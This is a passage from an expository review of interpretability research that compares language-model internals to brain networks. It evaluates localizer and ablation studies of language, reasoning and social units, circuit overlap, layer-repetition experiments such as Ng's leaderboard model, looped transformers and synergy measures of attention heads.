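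AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied these localizers to language models. They gave 18 models 240 sentences of 12 words each and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the residual stream after every layer. They treated each entry of the stream at each layer as a separate unit, which gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units in a Llama model with eight billion parameters. For each unit they computed Welch's $t$, a standard measure of how reliably two averages differ:

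$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_S - \bar{a}_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/240 + s_N^2/240}}.$$

Here $\bar{a}_S$ and $\bar{a}_N$ are the unit's average activation magnitudes on sentences and non-words, and $s_S$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations. A unit that averages 2.0 on sentences and 1.5 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 1 on both, has a $t$ of about 5.5. AlKhamissi and colleagues called the 1% of units with the highest $t$ the model's language network.

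The claim about how the selected units respond held up on new stimuli. They responded most to sentences, less to scrambled real words and to nonsense sentences with normal grammar, and least to scrambled non-words, a profile similar to that of the human language network. They also responded less to arithmetic and C++ code than to sentences.

### Removing the "language units"

AlKhamissi and colleagues then ablated the units in ten of the models. After they removed the top 1% from a Mistral model, it continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when they removed a random 1% instead. Removing only the top 0.125% clearly lowered scores on three sets of language tests, while removing the same number of random units had little effect.

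Within one set of tests, the models' performance fell far more on judging whether a sentence is acceptable and whether a review is positive than on two tasks that involve drawing inferences from a text. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the inference tasks may rely on other units as well.

The ablation is also harsher than removing single neurons. Each unit is an entry in a running sum, so setting it to zero after layer 10 erases everything the first ten layers added to it.

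These results support the claim that the units are necessary for language, since the models fail at language without them. The random ablations show that these units matter more than most others. But the results don't support the claim that the units are selective for language, because units necessary for every task would produce the same results.

Martin Schrimpf, one of the study's senior researchers, came close to making such a claim in EPFL's 2025 report on the work, *A step towards understanding machine intelligence the human way*. He compared the ablated models to stroke patients who lose language but keep their other abilities. He said the model produces gibberish but could probably still do well on everything else, though "we didn't test this".

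The paper suggests nearly the opposite. It says that a model without its language units can't understand its input and so can't do any task posed in words, which for these models means every task. Both statements could be true if the model can still reason but can't understand the question, like a person who can solve a problem but can't read it. Testing this would require a way to pose the question without language. In the EPFL report, Badr AlKhamissi, the paper's first author, proposes using models that also take images and checking whether they can still identify objects or do mathematics after the ablation.

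(The same report puts the number of crucial neurons at fewer than 100, or about 1% of units. In the Llama model above, 1% is about 1,310.)

### Outlier neurons

Hanna and colleagues argue that the collapse can be explained without a language network. If the localizer tends to select outlier neurons, which have unusually large activations, zeroing the selected units would make a model fail at everything, including language. Models depend on outliers so heavily that storing their values less precisely can ruin performance. The random ablations don't rule this out, since a random 1% of units contains only about 1% of the outliers.

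It is less clear that the localizer selects outliers. $t$ divides the difference in activity by the unit's variability, whereas a search for the largest raw difference would favour outliers. Size alone therefore doesn't put a unit near the top of the list. If the activity of the unit with averages of 2.0 and 1.5 were 20 times larger, it would average 40 and 30 with a standard deviation of 20, and its $t$ would still be about 5.5.

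In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) used a similar localizer to find units that respond to grammatical rules, by comparing correct sentences with incorrect versions. As a control, they took only correct sentences, randomly labelled half of them "incorrect", and ran the localizer separately on two halves of the data. If outlier units ranked highest whatever the contrast, the two runs would select many of the same units. The overlap was 1.03%, close to the 1.00% expected by chance.

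An outlier unit that responds more to sentences than to non-words would still be selected, though, and zeroing it would still cause general damage. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their own test with mean ablation, which does less of this damage, and still found larger drops for the grammar units than for random units. Applying mean ablation to the sentence-selective units would show how much of the original collapse came from setting their values specifically to zero.

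### Looking for reasoning and social units

The other two localizers gave mixed results. To find multiple demand units, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared units' responses to hard and easy arithmetic problems. If the top 1% of these units work like the brain's network, removing them should lower performance most on the hardest mathematics questions. Three of the ten models showed this pattern. To find theory of mind units, they used ten false-belief stories and ten false-photograph stories from brain research. They then tested the models on stories in which someone moves an object while another character is away. In four models, removing the theory of mind units lowered performance more than removing random units did.

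Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* with 11 language models and five models that also take images. They zeroed the 1% of units with the highest activation, the 1% with the lowest, or a random 1%, and tested the models on three sets of social questions and three sets of mathematical questions.

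Removing the top units did not do significantly more harm than both alternatives on any of the six tests. On one of the mathematics tests, removing the least active units did the most damage. The localizers also failed to separate the two abilities. On all three social tests, removing the units selected by the mathematics localizer lowered scores more than removing those selected by the social localizer.

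This is strong evidence against using these two localizers to find reasoning or social units, and it comes partly from the researchers who introduced the approach. It is weaker evidence that such units don't exist. The contrast between hard and easy sums, for example, may pick out units that respond to long numbers, and with only ten stories, accidental differences in wording can matter. The damage from ablating the least active units is harder to interpret because entries of the residual stream can be negative, so a "low" activation may be a large negative number that later layers depend on.

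Jamaa and colleagues recommend larger and more varied stimuli, and Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues tried this for theory of mind in *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026). They took four kinds of material from brain studies, about false beliefs, intentions in conversation, economic games and moral responsibility, and had GPT-5 write 100 new examples for each condition. In one example, Mia moves Tom's keys from a bowl to a drawer while he is out running, and the model has to predict where Tom will look first. With this larger set, they found causal evidence for theory of mind units, so the small number of stories may partly explain the earlier inconsistency.

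Tsvilodub and colleagues also asked whether the same units support *pragmatic reasoning*, which means working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. In humans, pragmatic reasoning and theory of mind appear to share brain regions. Across 48 models, accuracy on theory of mind tests correlated with accuracy on pragmatic tests ($r$ = 0.68), and predicted it better than scores on general language tests did. But scores can correlate without shared units, because some models are better at many things. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their overall evidence for shared mechanisms suggestive.

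### One language network or many?

The human language network responds to both grammar and word meaning, without separate areas for each. If a language model has a similar network, different grammatical tasks should use many of the same units.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched for the units behind 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. The results were reliable, with 63% to 95% of the units shared between searches that used different halves of the sentences for a phenomenon. Removing the units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units, though the average for individual models ranged from 0.8 to 20.9 points.

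Different phenomena shared units mainly when they involved agreement. Tests of agreement between a determiner and its noun ("this hat", "these hats") shared an average of 69% of their units, and tests of subject–verb agreement shared an average of 40%. Rules about quantifiers shared only 2% with one another, slightly less than they shared with unrelated rules. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. The models seem to have something like an agreement system, but the evidence doesn't suggest that one system handles all of grammar.

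Hanna and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using circuits instead of a localizer. They studied five models with two to eight billion parameters on ten main tasks. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet" or forming the plural of an invented word, and five tested its use, such as naming a country's capital or tracking which object is in which box. For each task, they found the smallest set of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that reached 85% faithfulness.

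They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that belong to either. If two circuits of 100 connections share 26, the overlap is 26/174, or 0.15. The median overlap was:

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap |
|---|---|
| Both about the form of language | 0.15 |
| Both about the use of language | 0.11 |
| One of each | 0.11 |

If the models had a separate language network, the form tasks should overlap little with the use tasks and a lot with each other. The overlap between form and use was low, but the overlap among the form tasks was barely higher than the rest. The pairs that overlapped a lot had more specific things in common. For example, naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital overlapped by 0.43.

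Hanna and colleagues tested whether the tasks overlap only because all of them involve reading text. They used arithmetic written in symbols and a task of repeating random tokens, and both overlapped with the form tasks about as much as the other use tasks did. Much of the overlap consisted of connections between MLP blocks, and every circuit included every MLP block.

Hanna and colleagues then ran each task with only another task's circuit intact. This test did separate form tasks from use tasks. Median faithfulness was 0.11 when both tasks were form tasks and 0.14 when both were use tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 when the circuit came from the other group. When they grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five form tasks fell into one cluster. The division was even clearer when they built circuits from whole components or from single entries of the components' outputs.

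Overlap counts every connection equally, whereas this test gives more weight to the connections that matter most to performance. The form tasks may therefore share a few important connections and differ in many minor ones. But a faithfulness of 0.11 means a circuit recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on the other task, far less than we would expect if a single network handled all of them.

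### Four domains in larger models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas, Fedorenko and de Varda, August 2026) provides the strongest evidence for brain-like specialization. It studies six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains that correspond to networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

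Han and colleagues did not look for neurons that are more active in one domain. For each task, they wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". They then scored every MLP neuron by *attribution patching*, a fast approximation of activation patching:

$$\text{score}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right) \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}.$$

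Here $z_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on each prompt, and $m$ is the model's margin in favour of the right answer. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the original and 1 on the alternative, and each extra unit of activation raises the margin by 0.2, its score is 0.4. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the prompts and also affects the answer. An outlier with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, however large that activation is, so the method avoids one of the main objections to the localizer.

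Han and colleagues kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores for each task. The overlap, measured as in Hanna's study, averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. In the smallest model, where 0.1% is 1,311 neurons, this means about 300 and 76 shared neurons. Tasks in the same domain therefore share about four times as many neurons as tasks in different domains, but most of the top neurons differ even within a domain. Grouping the tasks automatically by overlap nearly reproduced the four domains.

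Next, they ablated one task's neurons by replacing their activations with those from the alternative prompt, then tested the model on a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not.

| Source of the ablated neurons | Number of tasks | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
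| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The first study did not make this comparison. Removing the language neurons impairs language but barely affects reasoning, even though the reasoning tasks are posed largely in words. Formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs, so it dominates the same-domain average of 25.9. If each domain counts equally, the average is about 19 points within domains and 2.4 across them, which is still a large difference. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference was not statistically significant.

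The size of the drops depends heavily on what replaces the activations. An activation from the alternative prompt doesn't just remove information, it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also tried averages and zeros:

| Domain | Drop with misleading values | Drop with averages | Drop with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
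| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The drops were larger within domains than across them with every method, so the selectivity claim is well supported. The necessity claim is weaker. Removing information from the top formal-reasoning neurons lowers this model's scores on other formal tasks by only about 8 points, so the model can evidently get most answers right without them.

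### The GPT-2 control

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary. Social questions mention people and feelings, and physical ones mention objects and materials. The neurons might therefore respond to a question's subject matter and have little to do with reasoning about it.

To test whether the domains came simply from the wording of the prompts, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, a trained model that handles the language tasks but fails at the others. If wording were the cause, the domains should appear in GPT-2 too. GPT-2 showed a division between language and everything else, but hardly any between the three kinds of reasoning. With the language tasks excluded, overlap was only 1.6 times as high within domains as across them, a borderline significant difference ($p$ = 0.05).

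The control shows that the method doesn't find four domains in every network. It is weaker evidence about the role of vocabulary, because GPT-2 mostly favoured the same answer for both prompts in a pair. Attribution patching relies on the difference between the two prompts, so its scores may be mostly noise when that difference has little effect on the model's answer. A better control would be a model that answers the questions correctly from word associations alone, though it would be hard to build one.

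Han and colleagues also measured how similar the tasks' prompts are in meaning. Grouping tasks by this similarity matched the four domains much less well than grouping them by neurons. After they controlled for this similarity, belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap, but the effect was less than half as strong with the measure that best reflects the meaning of whole sentences as with the other similarity measures. So subject matter probably explains part of the overlap, but not all of it.

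### Why the two circuit studies differ

Hanna and colleagues found little sign of a unified language network when measuring overlap, while Han and colleagues report clear domains. Several differences in study design could explain the different results.

One difference between the studies is the number of parts they compared. Hanna and colleagues included enough connections to recover 85% of performance, including many of minor importance. Han and colleagues kept only the top 0.1% of neurons. When they widened the selection to the top 5%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, close to the 0.15 and 0.11 in Hanna's study. The figures measure different things, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that domains differ mainly in their most important neurons and share many of the rest.

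The studies also used different units. A connection between two MLP blocks counts as shared even if the tasks use different neurons inside those blocks, which hides any specialization among neurons. Li and Subramani found that circuits of neurons were much more specific to their tasks than circuits of heads and whole blocks. Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with what they call neurons, but these were entries in the output of a head or block, and thousands of MLP neurons may contribute to each entry.

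The choice of tasks also affects how much overlap is found. Nine of Han's formal-reasoning tasks are arithmetic, and several of these are the same problems in digits and in words. Five of the eight language tasks test agreement, the area of grammar in which Kryvosheieva and colleagues found the most sharing. Hanna's form tasks are more varied, which makes high overlap less likely.

Finally, Han's models are larger than Hanna's and were further trained to follow instructions. Specialization might grow with size, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show this. Running Han's tasks and method on Hanna's models would test it directly.

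Hanna and colleagues found a division when they measured performance, and Han's ablation evidence also concerns performance, so the results are closer than the headlines suggest. The main disagreement is whether the tasks within a domain share enough parts to count as one network.

### Selectivity without a computation

Han and colleagues establish that the neurons are selective for at least three of the four domains, but not what the neurons compute. The paired prompts rule out neurons that only indicate that a number comes next. Both "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =" need a number as the answer, so such neurons would be equally active on both and score zero. But neurons that turn a sum already worked out by earlier parts of the model into the right digits would score highly, because their activity would differ between the two prompts and affect the answer. Addition, multiplication and any Python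 task that prints a number would share these neurons, and language tasks would not need them, so they could be mistaken for reasoning neurons even though they only produce the output.

Han and colleagues scored each neuron only at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, so the neurons may help to write the answer rather than calculate it. One could test this by asking the model to repeat a number already stated in the text. If disrupting the neurons impairs this task too, they help to write numbers and may have no part in calculating them.

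The neurons for Han's four domains are intermixed in the same middle and late layers, and only language neurons are common in the early layers. A "reasoning network" in this sense is a set of neurons scattered among others, so removing whole layers would not isolate it. Calling such a network "modular" can wrongly suggest that it occupies its own area, like a module on a circuit board or the mapped regions that make up a network in the human brain.

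Han and colleagues suggest that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems, because the models resemble the brain in this respect. Brains might separate tasks to save energy, but training doesn't penalize a model for using more neurons, so the researchers propose that separation also keeps different computations from interfering with one another. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the study did not test it. All six models are transformers trained to predict text, much of it written by people, so they provide only limited evidence about intelligent systems in general. Han and colleagues also note that many of the 46 tasks haven't been tested in brain scanners, so the link to the brain rests partly on assumption.

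### Double dissociation without modules

Han and colleagues illustrate their result with a question about two rubber bands, one of which has spent several days in a hot car. The model's answer was physically correct but ungrammatical after they zeroed language neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, and grammatical but wrong after they zeroed physical-reasoning neurons. This is a double dissociation because each lesion spares the ability that the other impairs, as with the two gates in the toy adder.

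A double dissociation can arise even when both tasks depend on both components. Suppose components X and Y each contribute to grammar and to physics, and the model succeeds at a task when the total signal is at least 5.

| | Grammar | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| Signal from X | 6 | 4 |
| Signal from Y | 4 | 6 |
| Signal without X | 4 (fails) | 6 (succeeds) |
| Signal without Y | 6 (succeeds) | 4 (fails) |

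X and Y each supply at least 40% of the signal for both grammar and physics, but the threshold for success turns the modest difference between their contributions into an all-or-nothing one. Removing X therefore seems to abolish grammar and leave physics intact, and removing Y does the reverse. An experimenter who saw only successes and failures might call X the grammar module and Y the physics module.

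Neuropsychologists have known for decades that a double dissociation doesn't always imply separate modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries et al., 2026) cites a 1993 study by David Plaut and Tim Shallice, who showed that graded damage to a small artificial network modelling a reading disorder can produce these crossed deficits without separate modules.

Han and colleagues' main result averages over 2,070 pairs of tasks and comes with a separate measure of overlap, so it doesn't depend on a single double dissociation. But accuracy has a threshold, because an answer counts as right or wrong however narrow the margin. When they ablated the top 5% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B instead of the top 0.1%, the drop in accuracy grew from 2 points to almost 17 in other domains, and from 18 to 43 within domains. Some of the neurons in the wider selection evidently matter to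 more than one domain. Measuring how far each ablation reduces the model's margin, as well as whether the answer changes, would show how much the domains share.

### Aphasia tests for lesioned models

Three studies from 2026 compare damaged language models with patients who have *aphasia*, a loss of language after brain damage. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained models on the speech of patients with Broca's aphasia (halting and ungrammatical) or Wernicke's aphasia (fluent but confused), then disabled the components most involved in that training. Scores on a clinical test fell in a more aphasia-like way than after random lesions of the same size. Roll and colleagues zeroed weights in five models of about one billion parameters and compared 112,426 outputs with 6,000 samples of human speech, most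 of them from patients. Every symptom they looked for appeared in the models, but the mix was largely different. Repetition loops occurred in 43.4% of the models' outputs and 10.9% of the human samples, while trouble finding words occurred in 0.3% and 22.2%, respectively. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* finds that earlier lesion methods often produce "model scrambles", such as endless repetition or stray brackets, that experts don't mistake for aphasia. Its own method chooses which attention heads to disable with a classifier trained on patients' speech, and it produced the intended type of output in 38 of 42 attempts. However, the heads for different types of aphasia overlapped heavily. A search that selects lesions for aphasia-like output can also succeed even if the model's language abilities are not organized like a patient's.

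## Repeated layers, a "reasoning cortex" and "organs"

In *LLM Neuroanatomy* (2026), the first of a series of blog posts, David Noel Ng describes an experiment that does the reverse of a lesion study by running part of a network twice and recording what improves. Ng worked in neurobiology before taking up language models as a hobby, and his posts use organ analogies more freely than any of the studies described so far.

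### Running a block of layers twice

Ng used a version of Qwen2-72B, a model with 80 layers. To repeat a block, the model runs to the end of the block, goes back to the block's first layer, and continues to the end of the network. In a six-layer model, for example, repeating layers 2 and 3 gives the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 5. The weights stay the same, but on its second pass layer 2 receives the output of layer 3, which never happened in training.

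An 80-layer model has 80 blocks of one layer, 79 of two, and so on, for a total of 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 blocks, and Ng tried them all. To keep each trial short, Ng scored the models on a few arithmetic problems, which they had to answer immediately without writing out any steps, and on a test in which they rated emotions. Wrong numbers could earn partial credit, because the models often left off the last digit or swapped two digits.

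Repeating layers 45 to 51 gave the best combined result on the two tests. The seven extra layers make the model 87 layers deep and add about 9% to the computation per token. In mid-2024 the enlarged model took first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked thousands of downloadable models on six benchmarks.

The best of 3,240 scores on a handful of questions is bound to be partly luck. The leaderboard is a better test because Ng did not use its questions to choose the block. But first place doesn't show how much the repetition helped, because the model Ng started from was already strong. Ng, writing as dnhkng, adds in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* that the leaderboard's top four models in 2026 are all descendants of the enlarged one. Further training may also have contributed to those models' scores.

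### From blocks to organs

Ng's interpretation builds on a common three-stage picture of a language model. The early layers assemble tokens into meanings, the middle layers do most of the processing of those meanings, and the late layers turn the result into a prediction of the next token. Ng calls the first and last stages "token-to-thought" and "thought-to-token" organs and argues that a model needs only one copy of each, so repeating them should not help.

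Ng bases part of the argument on Base64, a code that rewrites text as letters and digits. Models can hold a conversation in Base64 and behave much as they do in English. Ng infers that the early layers translate the code into a form that the middle layers already use. One commenter objected that the training data must contain plenty of Base64, but this explains how a model learned the code and does not refute the inference about translation. Ng then asks why a model with a translation organ should not also have organs for mathematics and emotion.

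In the forum discussion, dnhkng compares the random weights at the start of training to undifferentiated stem cells and says the layers "later form 'organs'". The first post says "the reasoning cortex is organised into functional circuits", by which Ng means runs of neighbouring layers that each perform a complete operation and only work whole. (This is a different use of "circuit" from the usual one in interpretability.)

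The sweep supports two weaker conclusions. The layers are not interchangeable, since repeating some blocks helps and repeating others does harm, and at least one block in the middle of this model can run twice with some benefit. The name "reasoning cortex" also implies that the block reasons, although Ng chose the block using quick numerical guesses and emotion ratings. "Organ" implies that it has natural boundaries. Neither name describes the input to layer 45 or the output of layer 51.

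The claim about boundaries can at least be tested, and Ng offers some evidence for it. Repeating a single layer did nothing, and repeating too many made the model worse. In one part of the sweep, arithmetic improved when the repeated block ended at around layer 46, but the benefit disappeared when the block extended further, so Ng suggested that a different circuit begins there. However, the best block overall runs from layer 45 to 51, which crosses this boundary, and the emotion scores showed no matching improvement.

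A sharp edge in the scores may reflect a compromise between overlapping operations rather than the edge of an organ. Suppose one operation occupies layers 45 to 51 and another occupies layers 50 to 54. Repeating layers 45 to 51 repeats all of the first operation, which might add 5 points, and part of the second, which might subtract 2, for a net gain of 3. The best block to repeat is the one with the largest net gain, and its edges may not match those of any one operation.

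### Other reasons why repetition might help

Another possible explanation, based on the residual stream, is *gradual refinement*. Each layer may make only a small correction to the stream, so a second pass through some layers may correct it a little more. Suppose the ideal value of some entry in the stream is 8, and a block moves the entry halfway there. If the entry starts at 0, it reaches 4 after one pass and 6 after two. This improvement doesn't require an indivisible operation.

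Another explanation is that the middle layers share a format, so each can use the output of any other. This explains why repeating a block does so little damage, but not why it improves the model.

A third possibility is that repeating layers helps by weakening something harmful. Later training might have given the model a tendency that interferes with its arithmetic, and running the layers in an unusual order might disrupt that tendency more than the arithmetic. The second pass would then contribute nothing useful beyond this disruption.

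Three simple experiments on the best block would help to separate these explanations:

| Experiment | If the block is one whole operation | If layers refine gradually | If repetition weakens something harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one layer out of the second pass | Most of the gain disappears | The gain shrinks slightly | The gain may survive |
| Repeat one layer alone | No gain | A small gain | A gain if that layer carries the habit |
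| Skip the block entirely | The ability collapses | The model gets somewhat worse | The model may improve |

Another useful control would be to add the block's first output to the stream a second time without running the block again. If this helped as much as a real second pass, the benefit would come from a larger signal, not from extra reasoning.

Ng's report that single layers do nothing favours a whole operation over gradual refinement. The other evidence comes from different models.

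### Repeating and skipping in a newer model

Ng's first post prompted Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, to run a similar sweep on Qwen3-8B, a smaller and newer model with 36 layers. They tested the effects of repeating and skipping each block, using exam questions from six subjects. The largest improvement came from repeating a block around layers 18 to 22, just past the middle of the network, as in Ng's model.

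Repeating or skipping a block that included layers from both sides of layer 6 ruined accuracy. Skipping layers was harmful until layer 25, after which it was roughly neutral. Westerhoff and colleagues then converted the residual stream after each layer into a prediction of the next token and measured how similar the predictions were. The similarities also changed sharply at layers 6 and 25.

This agreement is good evidence for the shared format and for a rough version of the three stages. Skipping blocks before layer 25 generally hurt, which is evidence against the idea that repetition merely weakens something harmful, at least in this model. But the boundaries enclose about 19 layers, far more than the best block. They mark where the format changes and don't divide the middle of the network into separate organs.

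Ng's second and third posts extend the work to newer models and to comparisons across languages, which are another way to test for a shared format. If a sentence and its translation produce similar vectors in the middle layers but different ones in the early and late layers, the middle layers represent meaning in a form that depends little on the language. That would support the three-stage picture, but it would be equally compatible with gradual refinement and with organs.

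### Better reasoning or better formatting?

Westerhoff and colleagues mainly set out to reproduce Polar, a system that chooses a different sequence of layers for each question. Polar first searches for sequences that produce the right answer, then trains a small network, the *router*, to predict a good sequence from the question alone.

The search almost always finds a layer sequence that gives the right answer. Skipping layers works better than the normal order, repeating them works better than skipping, and combining the two works best. But the search continues until an answer matches the known solution, and with multiple-choice questions some of those matches will be lucky. Westerhoff and colleagues found that the sequences for one set of exam questions depended on the right answer's position in the list rather than its content. Undoing a single change in a successful sequence also usually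 brought the mistake back.

The router has to choose without access to the answer, so it is a fairer test. In the original set-up it raised accuracy, but only by repairing the format of the answers. One fixed sequence used for every question did this better. When Westerhoff and colleagues used a prompt that already produced the right format, the router's first choice was the normal order in all six models.

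The same problem could affect any study that repeats layers. A model that works out the right number and then adds a stray character will fail an automatic test. If repeating a block removes that character, the model's arithmetic will seem to improve. Ng's partial credit reduces this risk in the sweep, but not on the leaderboard, which used its own scoring. Checking how much probability each model gives to the correct digits would help distinguish better calculation from tidier output.

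Westerhoff and colleagues compare the layers to areas of the cortex and the router to the thalamus, a deep brain structure that helps direct signals between those areas. The analogy came with a prediction that a router could pick a better route for each input. The prediction failed, and they say that a working counterpart of the thalamus "remains to be found".

### Refinement as a calculation

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, give the refinement account a mathematical form. If a block turns the stream $x$ into $g(x)$, then its update is $F(x) = g(x) - x$. One can treat this update as a single large step along a curve, in the way that a simple numerical method approximates a moving object's path by following its current direction for one second. Shorter steps would follow the curve more closely. Instead of running the block $K$ times at full strength,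 Chen and colleagues therefore take $K$ steps of reduced size:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{1}{K}\,F(x_k).$$

Suppose a block always adds 4 to some entry, regardless of its current value, and the later layers have been trained on the result. Starting from 0, a normal pass gives 4, but a full second pass gives 8, which is too large for the later layers. Two half-steps give 2 and then 4, so the later layers receive their usual input. In the earlier example, where each pass closed half the distance to 8, a full second pass was an improvement. So whether plain repetition helps depends on which kind of update the block makes.

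In their experiments, plain repetition usually made the model worse. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) proposes a similar reason, that a second pass changes the scale of the activations and pushes them outside their normal range. This is consistent with Ng, who picked the best of 3,240 blocks and also says that feeding later layers into earlier ones usually makes a model worse.

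The reduced steps did better. With four middle layers, Chen and colleagues improved on the original model by more than 0.3 percentage points in 27 of 45 combinations of model and benchmark, and stayed within 0.3 points of it in another 12. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had one of the largest gains, from 57.1% to 59.8% on a set of exam questions. This is an absolute gain of 2.6 points and a relative gain of 4.6%, so reported results for repeated layers can look quite different depending on which figure is used. In the cleanest test, on a 30-billion-parameter model with settings fixed in advance, the average gain over eight benchmarks was about half a point.

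The number of layers mattered here too. In a 28-layer model, Chen and colleagues measured these changes in the average score on 16 tasks:

| Layers repeated with reduced steps | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.18 |
| 2 | +0.06 |
| 3 | +0.21 |
| 4 | +0.55 |
| 6 | −0.82 |
| 12 | −0.63 |
| All 28 | −27.73 |

The fall between four and six layers resembles Ng's sharp boundaries. The small gain from a single layer fits refinement better, although 0.18 points could be noise. Some of the improved models had not been through the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, so a harmful habit from that training can't explain their gains.

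The theory behind the method is less well supported than the results. Training fits the later layers to the output of one large step, so a more accurate curve gives them inputs they were not trained on. In a tiny network that Chen and colleagues built as an illustration, the error was 0.015 with the normal single step, 0.36 with two half-steps and 2.88 with two full steps (plain repetition).

The benefit also doesn't seem to last once a model can be trained further. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, added loops to models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and compared each with the same model trained identically without a loop. At 4 and 9 billion parameters, the looped model did no better. Only the smallest looped model beat both its counterpart without a loop and the best way of using the same amount of computation without a loop. If repetition let a model use its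 reasoning organ twice, one might expect the larger models to benefit too.

### The "synergistic core"

Two 2026 papers reach a similar view of the middle layers using a different method. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) and *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) liken these layers to brain regions that combine information from many sources. Earlier brain research had found a "synergistic core" in such regions and more redundancy in the regions for sensation and movement.

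*Synergy* is information that two sources provide only together. In the one-bit adder, the sum bit is 1 when exactly one input is 1. If the inputs are random, knowing one of them tells you nothing about the sum bit, but knowing both determines it. *Redundancy* is information that either source provides alone. The information that sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ carry about a target $Y$ divides into four parts:

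$$I(Y; X_1, X_2) = \text{redundancy} + \text{unique}_1 + \text{unique}_2 + \text{synergy}.$$

Ordinary information theory supplies too few equations to find all four, so researchers have to add a definition. Zhang and colleagues set redundancy equal to the information from the weaker source, which makes synergy equal to the joint information minus the information from the stronger source. In three simple cases, measured in bits, this gives:

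| Sources and target | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources are copies of the target | 1 | 0 |
| The target is the adder's sum bit | 0 | 1 |
| The target is a list of two independent sources | 1 | 1 |

The third row shows a known problem with such definitions. The formula gives nonzero values for both redundancy and synergy, even though the two sources have nothing in common and nothing combines them. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' definition for a single target produces the same three rows.

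To apply the idea to a language model, both groups had it generate text and recorded the length of each attention head's output vector at each token. This length measures how strongly the head acts, but not the content of its output. For each pair of heads, they calculated how much information the two strengths at one token provide about the two strengths at the next, and how much of this information remains synergistic or redundant across the two tokens. They then ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant.

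Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found the most synergistic heads in the middle layers of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. A DeepSeek model showed the same pattern when they studied its experts instead of its heads. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the transformer design alone doesn't produce it. Researchers have applied the same kind of measure to brains, so the comparison with brains, unlike most organ analogies, rests on a measured resemblance.

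It is less clear that a high score means heads combine information. The target is the pair's own future, so neither head has to use the other's output. By the formulas in Zhang and colleagues' paper, two heads that have no effect on each other, but whose strengths each carry one bit about their own next value, have 2 bits of lasting synergy and no lasting redundancy. The middle heads may therefore rank highly because they act more independently than other heads.

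### Removing the core

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ablated heads or experts in four models. Removing the most synergistic ones first changed the models' predictions more than removing components in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic 25% lowered scores on mathematics problems more than adding it to random components, and adding it to the most redundant ones did the least harm.

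These results support the claim that the group as a whole is necessary, but they don't show that the damage comes from lost integration. If the middle heads act independently, other heads can't replace them, and that alone would make removing them more damaging. The random components also came from the whole model, so the test doesn't separate the effect of synergy from that of position. Choosing random heads from the same middle layers would separate the two. A claim of selectivity would also need a comparison task, such as recalling simple facts.

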